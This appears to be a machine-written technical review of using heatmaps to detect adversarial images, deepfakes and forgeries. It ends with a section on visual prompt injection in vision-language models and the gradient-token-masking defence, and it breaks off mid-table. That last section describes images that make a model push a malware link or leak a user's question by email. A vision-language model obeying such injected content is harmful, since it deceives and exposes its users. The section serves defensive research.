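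Bhusal and colleagues found that noise changed the scores and heatmaps of attacked images more than those of clean images on MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, but less on the photographs in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Their explanation is that clean photographs lie close to the boundaries between classes, whereas attacks push images far into regions where the model has seen no training data and extra noise makes little difference. PASA therefore treats unusually stable photographs as suspicious.

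PASA was tested against FGSM, BIM, PGD, Auto-PGD and C&W attacks, most of them at several strengths, and compared with four other detectors that learn their thresholds from clean images.

| Dataset and network | PASA, average AUROC | PASA, AUROC on its worst attack | Best other detector, average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
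| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The averages are good for a detector given so little information about the attack, but detection rates vary widely between attacks. On the ImageNet ResNet, with a maximum change of 8/255 and thresholds set for 1% false alarms, PASA caught 99.1% of PGD attacks, 14.7% of BIM attacks and 3.9% of FGSM attacks. PGD and BIM are nearly the same algorithm, but in these tests PGD took 40 steps from a random start and BIM took 10 from the original image. If 1 image in 1,000 carried a perturbation, about 9% of alarms would be correct at the PGD detection rate and 0.4% at the FGSM rate.

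PASA also needs more knowledge of attacks than its thresholds suggest, because Bhusal and colleagues chose the noise level for each dataset that let PASA detect attacked images best.

The heatmap does help. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, the change in the heatmap alone worked almost as well as the full method, and on ImageNet, combining it with the change in class scores worked clearly better than using either one. With VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the class scores were the better signal. The two measurements can't be fully independent, because Bhusal and colleagues show that in a one-layer network the change in the heatmap is roughly proportional to the change in the score.

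PASA's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.98 to 0.69 against an adaptive attacker who tried to keep both the heatmap and the class scores close to those of the clean image. The attack still fooled the model every time, though it took 28 seconds per image instead of 0.07. PASA also did poorly on attacks that limit the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, with an AUROC of 0.59. It only raises an alarm and doesn't show an investigator which part of the image to look at.

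### Comparing the heatmaps of two classes

Sim and Song (2025), in *A Generalized Framework for Adversarial Attack Detection and Prevention*, replace the missing original with a guess at the correct class. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the suspect image to get label A.
2. Pass the image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds it, and classify the rebuilt image to get label B.
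3. Draw a Grad-CAM heatmap for each label and take the ten hottest pixels from each.
4. Calculate the silhouette coefficient of these 20 points, and flag the image if it is above zero.

The silhouette coefficient measures how clearly points fall into two separate groups. For one point it is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where *a* is the point's average distance to the rest of its own group and *b* is its average distance to the other group. Suppose the hottest pixels for "cat" are 4 pixels apart on average and 80 pixels from the hottest pixels for "dog". Then *s* is (80 − 4)/80, or 0.95, and the method raises an alarm. If the two groups lie on top of each other, *a* and *b* are about equal and *s* is close to zero.

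On CIFAR-10, the average F1 score over five attacks was 0.90 for MobileNetV2, 0.91 for ResNet18 and 0.92 for VGG16. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of attacks the method catches).

It isn't clear how much of this success comes from the heatmaps. If both heatmaps explain the same image, the two groups of points are identical whenever labels A and B agree. Each point then has a copy at distance zero in the other group, so *b* is nine tenths of *a* and the coefficient is −0.1. The detector would therefore raise an alarm only if the autoencoder had changed the label. A simpler detector could skip the heatmaps and raise an alarm whenever the label changes, but Sim and Song do not report how well that would work.

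The reported failures also stem from the labels. When the autoencoder changed the label of a clean image from cat to "dog", or from truck to "car", the hot pixels in the heatmap could move and set off a false alarm, in one case with a coefficient of about 0.9. When it failed to restore the correct label of an attacked image, the heatmaps matched and the attack went undetected.

Sim and Song trained the autoencoder and its classifier on 50,000 clean images and 50,000 attacked ones, made with either FGSM or PGD. The method also worked on C&W and DeepFool attacks, which it had not been trained on. It caught over 93% of images from AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, but pixel values in those images could differ from the originals by up to 77 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people would notice. Sim and Song did not test the method against an attacker who knew about the autoencoder.

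### NoiseCAM on traffic signs

NoiseCAM tries to draw the perturbation itself. Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues (2023), in *NoiseCAM*, start from two existing ways of weighting activation maps. Grad-CAM++ gives each map a single weight, and Layer-CAM gives each cell its own. Tan and colleagues reason that a map with a single weight shows both the object and the effect of the perturbation, while cell-by-cell weights keep only the object. Subtracting one from the other should leave the perturbation:

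$$M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \big(w_k - \mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})\big) A^k_{ij}\Big), \qquad w_k = \sum_{i,j} \frac{(g^k_{ij})^2}{2 (g^k_{ij})^2 + (g^k_{ij})^3 \sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}}\, \mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})$$

where $g^k_{ij}$ is the gradient of the predicted class's score at cell (*i*, *j*) of map *k*. The original detector counts the separate clusters in *M* and raises an alarm if there are more than three. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a perturbation made VGG16 see a space shuttle as a "lampshade", and NoiseCAM lit up. It stayed blank for the clean photograph and for a copy with random noise of the same strength.

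The subtraction can also highlight part of an unaltered image. In the earlier example of two animals, the fur map has the values (3, 0, 3), and the gradient is (2, 0, 0) because only the upper animal affects the score. The Grad-CAM++ weight is 1/7, so the differences are about (−1.86, 0.14, 0.14) and *M* is (0, 0, 0.43). NoiseCAM therefore marks the second animal as noise. It detects cells that are active but have little influence of their own, and a perturbation is only one possible cause.

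*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explainable AI for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2026) tests NoiseCAM more thoroughly, on German traffic signs. The researchers trained a small convolutional network that recognised 43 kinds of sign with 90.3% accuracy. They compared clean images, attacked images and images with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the perturbation. The face-recognition study lacked this third group, which separates the effect of an attack from that of any equally large disturbance.

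They reduced each NoiseCAM heatmap to one number and set the threshold at the median for the randomly noisy images, so about half of those images will be wrongly flagged as attacked. A useful detector would have to flag far more than half of the attacked images.

The detector flagged 38.1% of the attacked images. Its accuracy was 44.0%, precision 43.2% and AUROC 0.392. These figures imply that half of the test images were attacked and that the detector flagged about 50% of the unattacked ones, so it was more likely to flag an unattacked image than an attacked one.

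In a second test, the researchers took the threshold from separate validation images and varied the strength of an FGSM attack.

| Detector | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NoiseCAM | 0.52–0.53 | 51.8–52.9% |
| Grad-CAM++ weights alone | 0.50–0.55 | 49.3–49.4% |
| Model's confidence | 0.78–0.83 | 57.1–67.1% |

NoiseCAM was barely better than guessing. As the attack got stronger, the share of attacked images that it caught fell from 45.2% to 32.3%, even though the strongest attacks fooled the network more than 90% of the time. Checking the network's own confidence, which needs no heatmap, caught over 90% of attacks. But at these accuracies, it would also flag more than half of the unattacked images in a balanced test. The paper describes the confidence method as less accurate than NoiseCAM, but its own figures show the opposite.

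Results also varied by sign. At the highest attack strength, AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.76 for the three best classes, including "no passing" and the 60 km/h limit. For road works, "keep left" and the 20 km/h limit, it was around 0.35 or lower. A single threshold won't work for both groups, since a high value suggests an attack on some signs and a clean image on others.

Much of the failure came from how similar the heatmaps were for clean and attacked signs. Even on clean signs, NoiseCAM highlighted the digits and other strong contrasts inside the sign. On attacked signs, it highlighted much the same areas, but the highlighting was slightly weaker and more spread out.

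The researchers conclude that heatmap inconsistencies are not enough to detect attacks reliably in this setting. They recommend NoiseCAM for analysing failures and auditing models, and suggest combining it with other signals such as the model's uncertainty.

That conclusion is sound for small images, but the test doesn't show how NoiseCAM performs on large photographs. The signs measured only 32 by 32 pixels, and the network was much shallower than the VGG16 for which Tan and colleagues designed the method. The study also describes the DLFuzz attack in its methods but reports most of its results for FGSM. Even so, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explainable AI for Adversarial Attack Detection* gave NoiseCAM a harder test than PASA or the silhouette method faced, because it included randomly noisy images as well as clean and attacked ones.

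### Ordinary noise, blur and compression

Most images that reach a classifier have already been altered by sensor noise, camera shake, resizing or JPEG compression. A detector that compares an image with a processed copy has to cope with all of these. Tan and colleagues blurred three versions of the space shuttle photograph, one attacked, one with random noise and one clean, and VGG16 then misclassified all three. A detector that flagged every image whose prediction changed after blurring would have wrongly flagged the clean photograph too.

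Compression can also erase the signal. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) tested a detection method that doesn't use heatmaps. It smoothed each image with a small median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and measured how much a deepfake detector's score changed. With the best of six detectors, this separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.98, but the signal collapsed at JPEG quality 70.

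Detectors built to flag any image unlike the training data do no better. Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 of them. One, SCALE, had an AUROC of 0.002 against PGD on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, so it rated almost every attacked image as more normal than the clean ones. Reversing its output would catch PGD nearly perfectly but lower its AUROC against FGSM from 0.66 to 0.34. Another detector, MDS, scored above 0.99 against PGD but close to 0.5 against FGSM and DeepFool. Lorenz and colleagues see a trade-off in which detectors tend to be good at spotting either natural changes or attacks, but rarely both.

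An attack differs from ordinary noise in its direction. In the calculation with 150,528 values, both kinds of change were equally large, but only the one aligned with the model's gradient changed the score. To measure that effect, a defender would need the score from before the attack, which each of these detectors estimates indirectly. Their estimates work against some attacks on some networks. None of the three detectors has a published false-alarm rate for images with everyday blur or compression, so a defender would have to measure that rate on their own images before relying on an alarm.

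## Edited faces and forged photographs

Heatmaps for edited photographs usually explain a detector trained to label images "real" or "fake", so a hot region shows what raised the score for "fake". The detector may have learned to use any trace that separates the two groups in its training data, including traces outside the edit.

### Traces outside the edit

Inpainting tools use a generator to repaint a chosen part of a photograph. Many compress the whole photograph with an autoencoder, repaint the chosen part in compressed form, and then decode the whole image. Decoding also slightly changes the rest of the photograph, mainly by removing fine sensor noise.

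*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* tests whether detectors respond to this side effect. The researchers restored the original pixels everywhere outside the repainted area in 30,000 inpainted photographs. The table shows how often five detectors correctly told real images from edited ones. Guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Ordinary inpainting | Original background restored |
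|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% |
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% |
| Hive Moderation (commercial) | 91.4% | 54.8% |
| Sightengine (commercial) | 92.6% | 55.5% |

Corvi2023 detected 89.0% of the ordinary edits but only 11.4% of those with a restored background. When the researchers passed real photographs through the autoencoder without editing them, Corvi2023 labelled 91% of them fake. Replacing all the generated content with real content changed the share of "fake" labels by only about 1 percentage point.

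A faithful heatmap for Corvi2023 would therefore highlight the background. This would be literally correct, because the background pixels did change, but it would not help someone who wants to know whether a generator added the knife in a suspect's hand. Some widely used editing tools can already restore the background, which removes this trace.

File compression can mislead a detector in a similar way. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on product photographs from a marketplace's customer reviews and on AI-generated imitations. The real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. Their best detector scored 0.9999 for the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.09. The score fell to 0.7254 when they converted the generated test images to WebP. Much of the detector's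 success had therefore come from recognising the file format.

The detector was then retrained with the generated images converted to WebP. It did very well on converted images, but it gave generated images in their original JPEG format a median fake probability of 0.0004, because it had learned to recognise the conversion. Putting the real and generated images through the same final conversion before training worked much better, with a score of 0.892 on the original files. A heatmap from either of the earlier detectors could look convincing even if it showed a response to compression.

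Borders are a more useful trace, but they also show only part of the edit. When someone copies an object from one genuine photograph into another, the inside of the object has the texture and noise of a real photograph, so the best evidence may be along its outline. Suppose the object measures 100 by 100 pixels and the heatmap highlights a band 10 pixels wide, centred on its edge. The band contains 4,000 pixels, of which 1,900 are inside the object, so the intersection over union is 1,900/12,100, or 0.16. Despite this low score, an investigator could easily find the object from the heatmap.

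### Altering the highlighted parts of a face

In *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection*, Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues (2024) tested which heatmaps find the regions that a deepfake detector relies on. They trained their detector, a convolutional network called EfficientNetV2, on FaceForensics++, which contains 1,000 real videos and 4,000 fakes made with four methods. DeepFakes and FaceSwap replace the face, Face2Face transfers another person's expressions, and NeuralTextures changes expressions around the mouth.

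They compared Grad-CAM++ with LIME and three other methods that alter the image and watch the output:

- RISE averages thousands of random masks, weighted by the score the detector gives each masked image.
- SHAP divides the score among the parts of the image by a rule from game theory.
- SOBOL measures how much of the variation in the output each region accounts for.

For each fake image, the test works as follows:

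1. Divide the image into about 50 segments of similar pixels.
2. Average the heatmap over each segment and select the one, two or three hottest. For LIME, take its highest-scoring segments directly.
3. Add faint noise to the selected segments only, changing no value by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255.
4. Adjust the noise for up to 50 rounds, stopping if the detector changes its answer to "real".

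A good heatmap should highlight segments where this attack often succeeds, so lower detection accuracy after the attack indicates a better heatmap. Tsigos and colleagues used noise because earlier work had found that blanking or blurring parts of a face could distort it and have unexpected effects, sometimes raising detection accuracy.

The table shows the detector's accuracy after attacks on the three hottest segments, using 1,270 images for each kind of fake.

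| Heatmap | DeepFakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 24.5% | 48.4% | 55.9% | 19.7% | 37.1% |
| SOBOL | 49.0% | 51.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% | 47.2% |
| SHAP | 45.0% | 63.7% | 54.3% | 34.4% | 49.4% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 57.1% | 73.7% | 72.8% | 43.2% | 61.7% |
| RISE | 68.6% | 62.2% | 73.4% | 51.3% | 63.9% |
| No attack | 97.8% | 97.7% | 98.2% | 92.4% | 96.5% |

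Grad-CAM++ came fourth on three kinds of fake and last on Face2Face. It did better when the attack used only the hottest segment, ranking third on average, so that segment was often reasonable but the next two added less. In the examples Tsigos and colleagues show, it marked the area near the eyes of a DeepFakes image but missed the changes around the mouth, and it highlighted no clear region in a Face2Face image.

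The test probably favours LIME because LIME scores whole segments directly, while the other methods' heatmaps have to be averaged over segments they weren't designed for. Tsigos and colleagues also averaged Grad-CAM++ over all the convolutional layers, although CAM methods usually use a late one. An earlier test, which selects segments using the heatmap of the matching real image, gave a different ranking on a smaller sample. SOBOL came first on three of the four kinds of fake, and Grad-CAM++ again did poorly.

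A bigger limitation is that the test has no random segments for comparison. Optimised noise in a region can sometimes change a prediction even if that region had little to do with the original prediction. Even a perfect score would show only that the heatmap had found what influenced the detector, because the test doesn't compare the heatmap with the edited area.

### Heatmaps compared with edit masks

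*A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach for Robust Deepfake Detection* (2025) compares Grad-CAM heatmaps and maps of compression and noise traces with the edit masks of two older face datasets. In 82% of the fakes that the detector caught, at least one of the two maps had an intersection over union of 0.3 or more with the edit. This test is generous because only one map has to pass, and it has no baseline. If the altered face fills 40% of a cropped picture, a map that highlights every pixel scores 0.4 and passes.

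Kuturin and colleagues used newer generators and stricter controls. They collected 368 local edits, made by inserting an object with gpt-image-2 or repainting an area with FLUX or Bria. They tested 17 heatmap methods on 200 of these edits, with a random map for comparison. Like the random map, two of the 17 methods do not use the detector. One is a blob in the middle of the picture, and the other is an edge-detection filter.

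The researchers measured localisation by average precision, which ranks pixels from hottest to coldest and is higher when edited pixels come first. A perfect ranking scores 1. They also blurred the hottest regions in stages and measured how much more the detector's score fell than when they used a random map. The table shows some of their results.

| Map | Average precision on the edit | Extra fall in score compared with a random map |
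|---|---|---|
| Region ensemble (their own) | 0.466 | 0.155 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.462 | 0.037 |
| Edge detector | 0.380 | 0.015 |
| Attention rollout | 0.360 | 0.159 |
| Occlusion | 0.256 | 0.176 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.183 | −0.002 |
| Random | 0.170 | 0 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.164 | 0.025 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.112 | 0.006 |

The CAM methods did no better than chance at finding what the detector used. Their scores, like those of the blob and the edge detector, differed from the random map's by no more than the margin of error. Their average precision was also close to the random map's or below it. Kuturin and colleagues left out Score-CAM because of the computation it requires, so these results don't show whether its weights would have helped.

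Occlusion found regions that mattered to the detector, but many of them lay outside the edit. The central blob matched the edits well because most edits were near the centre, but it contains no information about the detector or the photograph. The region ensemble, which combines three methods and works on segments of similar pixels, did well both at finding regions that mattered to the detector and at matching the edits. On small edits it scored 0.336 to the blob's 0.290, but on the eight largest the blob scored 0.925 to the ensemble's 0.743.

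For the full set of edits, Kuturin and colleagues also kept only the hottest 20% of the region ensemble's heatmap and got an average intersection over union of 0.259. With this cutoff, an edit that fills 10% of the view can score at most 0.5, and a random map would score about 0.07. The heatmap was therefore informative about where the edits were, but it outlined them far from exactly.

These scores are hard to generalise for two reasons. First, the detector was trained on fully generated images and classified only 75 of the 200 local edits as fake, so most of the heatmaps are for edits it missed. Counting those misses as zero lowers the region ensemble's average precision to 0.200. Second, the masks mark only the area each tool was asked to change. With gpt-image-2, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the mask, compared with 1.1% for FLUX and 0.2% for Bria.

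### Using the heatmap as the edit mask

Tracing every edit in a training set is slow, so some researchers train a classifier on images labelled only "edited" or "genuine" and use its class activation map to estimate where the edit is. This is called weakly supervised localisation.

In *Context-Aware Weakly Supervised Image Manipulation Localization with SAM Refinement*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2025) combine such a heatmap with Segment Anything (SAM), a general model that outlines objects. Their method works as follows:

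1. Train a part-convolutional, part-transformer network to classify photographs as edited or genuine. An edge filter inside the network strengthens its response to borders.
2. For a suspect photograph, compute a class activation map from each part of the network and combine the two.
3. Turn the result into a rough mask and draw a rectangle around its largest connected area.
4. Find the hottest and coldest points of the heatmap.
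5. Give SAM the photograph, the rectangle and the two points, marking the hottest as inside the edit and the coldest as outside. SAM's outline is the final mask.

The next table compares the pixel-level F1 scores of this method with those of MVSS-Net, which learned from true masks.

| Test set | Trained on labels only | MVSS-Net, trained on masks |
|---|---|---|
| CASIAv1 | 0.300 | 0.452 |
| Columbia | 0.382 | 0.638 |
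| Coverage | 0.190 | 0.453 |
| IMD2020 | 0.368 | 0.260 |
| Average | 0.310 | 0.451 |

For a single image, an F1 of 0.310 corresponds to an intersection over union of 0.18, and an F1 of 0.451 to 0.29. Marking the whole picture as edited would give an F1 of 0.18 if the edit filled 10% of it and 0.40 if it filled 25%, so the label-trained method's average isn't far above what a mask that gives no information about where the edit is can get.

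The two methods were much closer at detecting edited images, with average AUROCs of 0.805 and 0.826. A network can therefore learn to recognise edited photographs almost as well without masks and still be much worse at showing where the edit is. SAM did little to close this gap, raising the average F1 from 0.280 to 0.310, because it can tidy the outline of a region but cannot detect when the heatmap has marked the wrong object.

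More recent methods have made limited progress. *A Unified Framework for Image Manipulation Localization Under Multi-Type Weak Supervision* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists five methods that learn from image labels alone, with average F1 scores from 0.198 to 0.338. The highest score is for the paper's own method, UniIML, which also uses suggestions from a vision-language model. On three test sets that neither method had trained on, UniIML with image labels scored about half as high as FRD-Net, a 2026 method trained on masks.

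| Test set | UniIML, image labels | UniIML, scribbles | FRD-Net, masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIAv1 | 0.365 | 0.709 | 0.722 |
| IMD2020 | 0.264 | 0.518 | 0.488 |
| Columbia | 0.474 | 0.726 | 0.895 |

Scribbles are a few pen strokes on the edited and genuine parts of each training image. They take seconds to draw and recover most of the difference, so image labels mainly lack information about location. Longer training does not reliably make up for this. Between 10 and 70 rounds of training, UniIML's score with image labels rose from 0.279 to 0.382 on CASIAv1 but fell from 0.517 to 0.380 on Columbia.

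Published scores can look much better if researchers choose the test images by their heatmaps. Wang and Abhayaratne (2025), in *Weakly-supervised Localization of Manipulated Image Regions Using Multi-resolution Learned Features*, combined Grad-CAM with a segmentation model and reported an F1 of 0.682, against 0.238 for ManTraNet, which was trained on masks. But they tested on 40 images they had picked by hand because the classifier had labeled them correctly and the heatmap already roughly marked the edit. With two other segmentation models, the scores on the same images were 0.310 and 0.365.

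Training on masks has its own weakness when the edits come from generators. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Less Supervision, Better Generalization* that this training teaches a model to treat everything outside the mask as genuine, including traces left by the generator's autoencoder. The model then relies more on patterns specific to one generator. MaskCLIP, which was trained on masks, had an intersection over union of 0.686 on edits made with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the generator used for its training edits, but only 0.148 on edits made with Flux.1.

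Lee and colleagues' method learns from "real" and "fake" labels but doesn't use a class activation map. It passes the image through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and measures how much each area changes, because generated content often changes less than real content. It then scores 256 patches, and training pushes the scores of the most suspicious patches in fake images above those in real images. They report that it beat all the mask-trained methods they tested when wholly generated pictures were included and when the test images came from other datasets.

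### Comparing a patched face with the original

In *Diffusion-Driven Deceptive Patches*, Sayyafzadeh, Chi and Bernadin (2026) study adversarial patches that interfere with face verification, which tests whether a photograph shows a particular person. For the forensic part of the study, they compare each patched photograph with the unpatched original. They flag the image if any of the checks exceeds its threshold.

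| Check | What it needs besides the suspect image | Shows where the change is |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual hashes | the original or its stored hashes | no |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | the original | no, as used here |
| Difference in each segment | the original | yes |
| Contours and colour differences | the original | yes |
| ResNet50 activation map | nothing to draw it, but the original to compare it | roughly |

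A perceptual hash is a short code that stays nearly the same when an image changes only slightly. The simplest of the four in the study divides a greyscale image into blocks and records a 1 for each block brighter than average and a 0 for the rest. The other three record either differences between neighbouring pixels or patterns at different scales. Sayyafzadeh and colleagues count the digits that differ between the two photographs' hashes and flag any count above 5.

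A small patch may not change enough digits of the hash to be detected. The pipeline puts patches of 50 by 50 pixels on photographs of 178 by 218, so a patch covers 6.4% of the picture. On a grid of 8 by 8 blocks, a common choice, that is about four blocks. Changing only those four would not be enough for this hash to flag the image, although the other hashes might still do so.

The segmentation check divides the face into areas of similar colour and averages the pixel differences in each. It flags any segment whose difference is more than two standard deviations above the mean. Suppose four of 100 segments lie under the patch and have a difference of 40, while the others have a difference of 1. The mean is 2.6 and the standard deviation 7.6, so the threshold is about 17.8 and only the four patched segments exceed it. Because the threshold is relative, a photograph that had only been saved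 again as a JPEG would probably still have a few segments that differ more than the rest and set off a false alarm.

For the colour check, the researchers convert both photographs to LAB, a colour space that separates lightness from colour, and subtract one from the other. The result is also called a heatmap, but no model is involved. It shows where the pixels changed but not whether the change affected face verification. As with other rescaled heatmaps, even a trivial change produces a spot at full brightness.

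The activation map comes from the last convolutional block of ResNet50. Like the grid in SpaNN, it isn't computed for a target class, so a strong response may not have affected a prediction. For a 224-pixel image, the map is 7 by 7 cells, and a 50-pixel patch would be about two cells wide. Subtracting the two photographs locates the patch far more precisely.

The activation map adds some evidence that the patch changed a network's internal response, but this is weak evidence that the patch fooled the verifier, because the system's identity features come from a different network, InceptionResnetV1. Chakraborty and colleagues also found in face-recognition tests that heatmaps can shift when accuracy hardly changes.

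Sayyafzadeh and colleagues report a detection rate only for SSIM. All 500 patched photographs scored between 0.935 and 0.958, below the threshold of 0.98, so the rate was 100%. (The text describes the scores as above the threshold, but the figures in the table are below it.) A rule that flagged every image would also have detected all 500, and the false-alarm rate is unknown because they don't report results for unpatched photographs that were compressed or resized.

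These checks suit an archive that keeps the original file or its hashes. They are much less useful at a border gate, where the stored passport photograph and the new one differ in pose, lighting and background even if nobody has tampered with either. When the original is available, an investigator can test the patch's effect by pasting the original pixels back over it and rerunning the face verifier.

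## Hidden instructions in images given to vision-language models

A visual prompt injection can replace a vision-language model's answer while the picture still looks ordinary. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user asked Qwen2-VL, an open model, for three multiplication questions, and the altered image made it invite the user to download a guide from malware.com instead. In another, the model copied the user's question into a command to send an email, which would leak the question if the model could run such commands.

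To draw a heatmap for a reply like this, someone first has to choose which number it should explain. A classifier gives one score per class. A vision-language model writes its answer one output token at a time, each a word or part of a word, and calculates new probabilities at every step:

$$P(t_1, \ldots, t_l \mid x, y) = \prod_{i=1}^{l} P(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1}, x, y)$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* is the image and the *t*s are the output tokens. An answer of 50 tokens has 50 probabilities, and each depends on the image, the question and the earlier tokens.

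### Readable text and perturbations

An attacker can write an instruction in the picture or encode it in a perturbation. Character recognition can extract written instructions for a person or a text filter to check, but it can't extract anything from a perturbation, which contains no letters.

A heatmap can sometimes show the effect of written words in an image. *gScoreCAM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a caption. CLIP gave a photograph of an apple 85.6% for "Granny Smith" and 0.4% for "iPod". When a note reading "iPod" was stuck to the apple, the score for "iPod" rose to 99.7%. The heatmaps for the two captions still separated the apple from the note, so Chen and colleagues attribute the error to forcing CLIP to choose one caption for a scene with several objects.

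### Adapting CAM to CLIP

CLIP gives each caption a single score, so CAM methods need little change to work with it. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes a version of Grad-CAM that replaces the class score with the similarity between image and caption.

Score-CAM, which masks the image with each activation map in turn, also works but is slow. The last convolutional layer of one large CLIP model has 3,072 maps, so a single heatmap takes 3,073 model runs. Chen and colleagues' gScoreCAM ranks the maps by their average gradient and applies Score-CAM only to the top 300. The ranking adds little accuracy. gScoreCAM located 20.8% of the objects in a set of crowded photographs, compared with 18.6% when the 300 maps were chosen at random.

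Gradient-based heatmaps are harder to produce for transformers. Only one summary token from the last layer of CLIP's transformer enters the similarity score, so the gradients for all the other tokens in that layer are zero. Chen and colleagues therefore had to use the layer before it. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) reports that Grad-CAM on this transformer highlights unrelated points, and suggests that the features of such layers are unsuitable for CAM.

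All these methods produce a single heatmap for the whole caption. Khan and Lee (2026) point out in *What does CLIP see per token?*, an XAI4CV workshop paper, that such a heatmap tends to highlight only the dominant object. If an investigator enters "a dog beside a printed label", the heatmap may highlight mostly the dog and leave the label dark.

Their method, TCLIP, draws a heatmap for each word. It takes the vectors for the words and the image tokens from the last layer, projects them into the space where CLIP compares images with text, and calculates

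$$S_{ij} = \frac{T_i \cdot I_j}{\lVert T_i \rVert \, \lVert I_j \rVert}$$

where $T_i$ is the vector for word *i* and $I_j$ is the vector for image token *j*. The values in row *i* form the heatmap for that word. TCLIP repeats this for 25 slightly shifted copies of the image and combines the results, which makes the heatmap less coarse. For "a woman with her dog and cat", it located all three separately.

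| Method | Image encoder | Objects located | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | convolutional | 11.6% | 1 |
| Score-CAM | convolutional | 20.4% | 3,073 |
| gScoreCAM | convolutional | 20.8% | 301 |
| gScoreCAM | transformer | 12.7% | 301 |
| TCLIP | transformer | 19.1% | 25 |

An object counts as located if a box around the main hot area of the heatmap has an intersection over union of at least 0.5 with the true box. The best method failed to locate about four in five objects.

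TCLIP measures how closely a part of the image resembles a word, but CLIP computes its own score from the summary tokens, so a region highlighted in the heatmap may not have affected that score.

### A heatmap for each word of an answer

Another problem with models that write answers is that earlier words affect the heatmaps of later ones. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows a caption that mentions a plate and then a fork. An ordinary CAM heatmap for "fork" also highlighted the plate.

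The method, TAM, averages the heatmaps of the earlier words, giving more weight to words more closely related to the current one. It then scales this average to fit the current heatmap as closely as possible and subtracts it. Suppose the heatmap for "fork" has a value of 2 on the plate and 3 on the fork, and the average has 4 on the plate and 0 on the fork. The best-fitting scale factor is 0.5, so the subtraction leaves 0 on the plate and 3 on the fork. Finally, a filter removes isolated bright spots.

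TAM's subtraction could be a disadvantage with an injected reply. If one altered region produced every word of a malicious link, TAM might remove that region from the heatmaps of the later words because it was already highlighted for the first.

Li and colleagues checked whether the heatmaps matched the objects named in captions, and chose not to test faithfulness by masking. Masking part of the image may change the model's sentence so that the word under study no longer appears. A tester can partly avoid this by keeping the original answer fixed and recalculating its probability with the masked image. *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026) uses TAM to study descriptions of art, but neither study covers attacked images.

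### How GTM finds the tokens behind an attack

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether an injection needs the whole image. They replaced a run of neighbouring image tokens with zeros, starting at each position in turn, and measured how often the attack still worked. Most positions made little difference, but zeroing certain short stretches sharply reduced the attack's success. They found this pattern with a perturbation over the whole image, with a patch 100 pixels wide, and also with a jailbreak, an attack that makes a model produce content it was trained to refuse.

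A perturbation can change every pixel and still depend on a few tokens. Gradient Token Masking (GTM) is a defence designed to find and remove these tokens.

The ideal score for an image token would be the gradient of the probability of the attacker's whole reply, but calculating it is slow because it requires working back through every word. Using only the first output token is faster, but this fails if the attack leaves that token unchanged. For example, the normal answer might begin "The image shows" and the attacker's reply "The guide is available". Both begin with "The", so the probability of that word doesn't help much to explain why the rest changed.

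The softmax makes this worse because it shrinks the gradient when the model is confident. If the model gives a word probability *p*, the gradient of log *p* with respect to that word's raw score is 1 − *p*, which falls from 0.70 at *p* = 0.30 to 0.01 at *p* = 0.99. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the attacked and clean images produce the same first word, that word's gradient on the attacked image equals its gradient on the clean image plus an error that shrinks as the perturbation gets smaller. Ranking tokens by this gradient mostly finds the parts of the image that support the ordinary word "The".

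GTM instead uses the hidden state $h_1$, the vector in the model's last layer from which it predicts the first word. The score of image token $e_j$ is

$$s_j = \big\lVert \nabla_{e_j} \lVert h_1 \rVert_2 \big\rVert_2$$

This measures how quickly the length of $h_1$ changes when the token changes. It doesn't depend on which word comes first, and the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's goal. For each image and question, GTM works as follows:

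1. Convert the image into image tokens.
2. Run the model far enough to get $h_1$.
3. Run backwards once to calculate the score of every image token.
4. Replace the 5% of image tokens with the highest scores by zeros.
5. Generate the answer from the remaining image tokens and the question.

In an image with 1,000 tokens, GTM would zero 50.

### An example of the ranking

Suppose that $h_1$ is (3, 4), so its length is 5, and that each image token is a single number. The second column of the table shows how fast $h_1$ changes as each token increases. The score is 3/5 of the first part of that change plus 4/5 of the second, ignoring the sign of the total.

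| Image token | Change in $h_1$ | GTM score | Effect on the attacker's reply, case 1 | Effect on the attacker's reply, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
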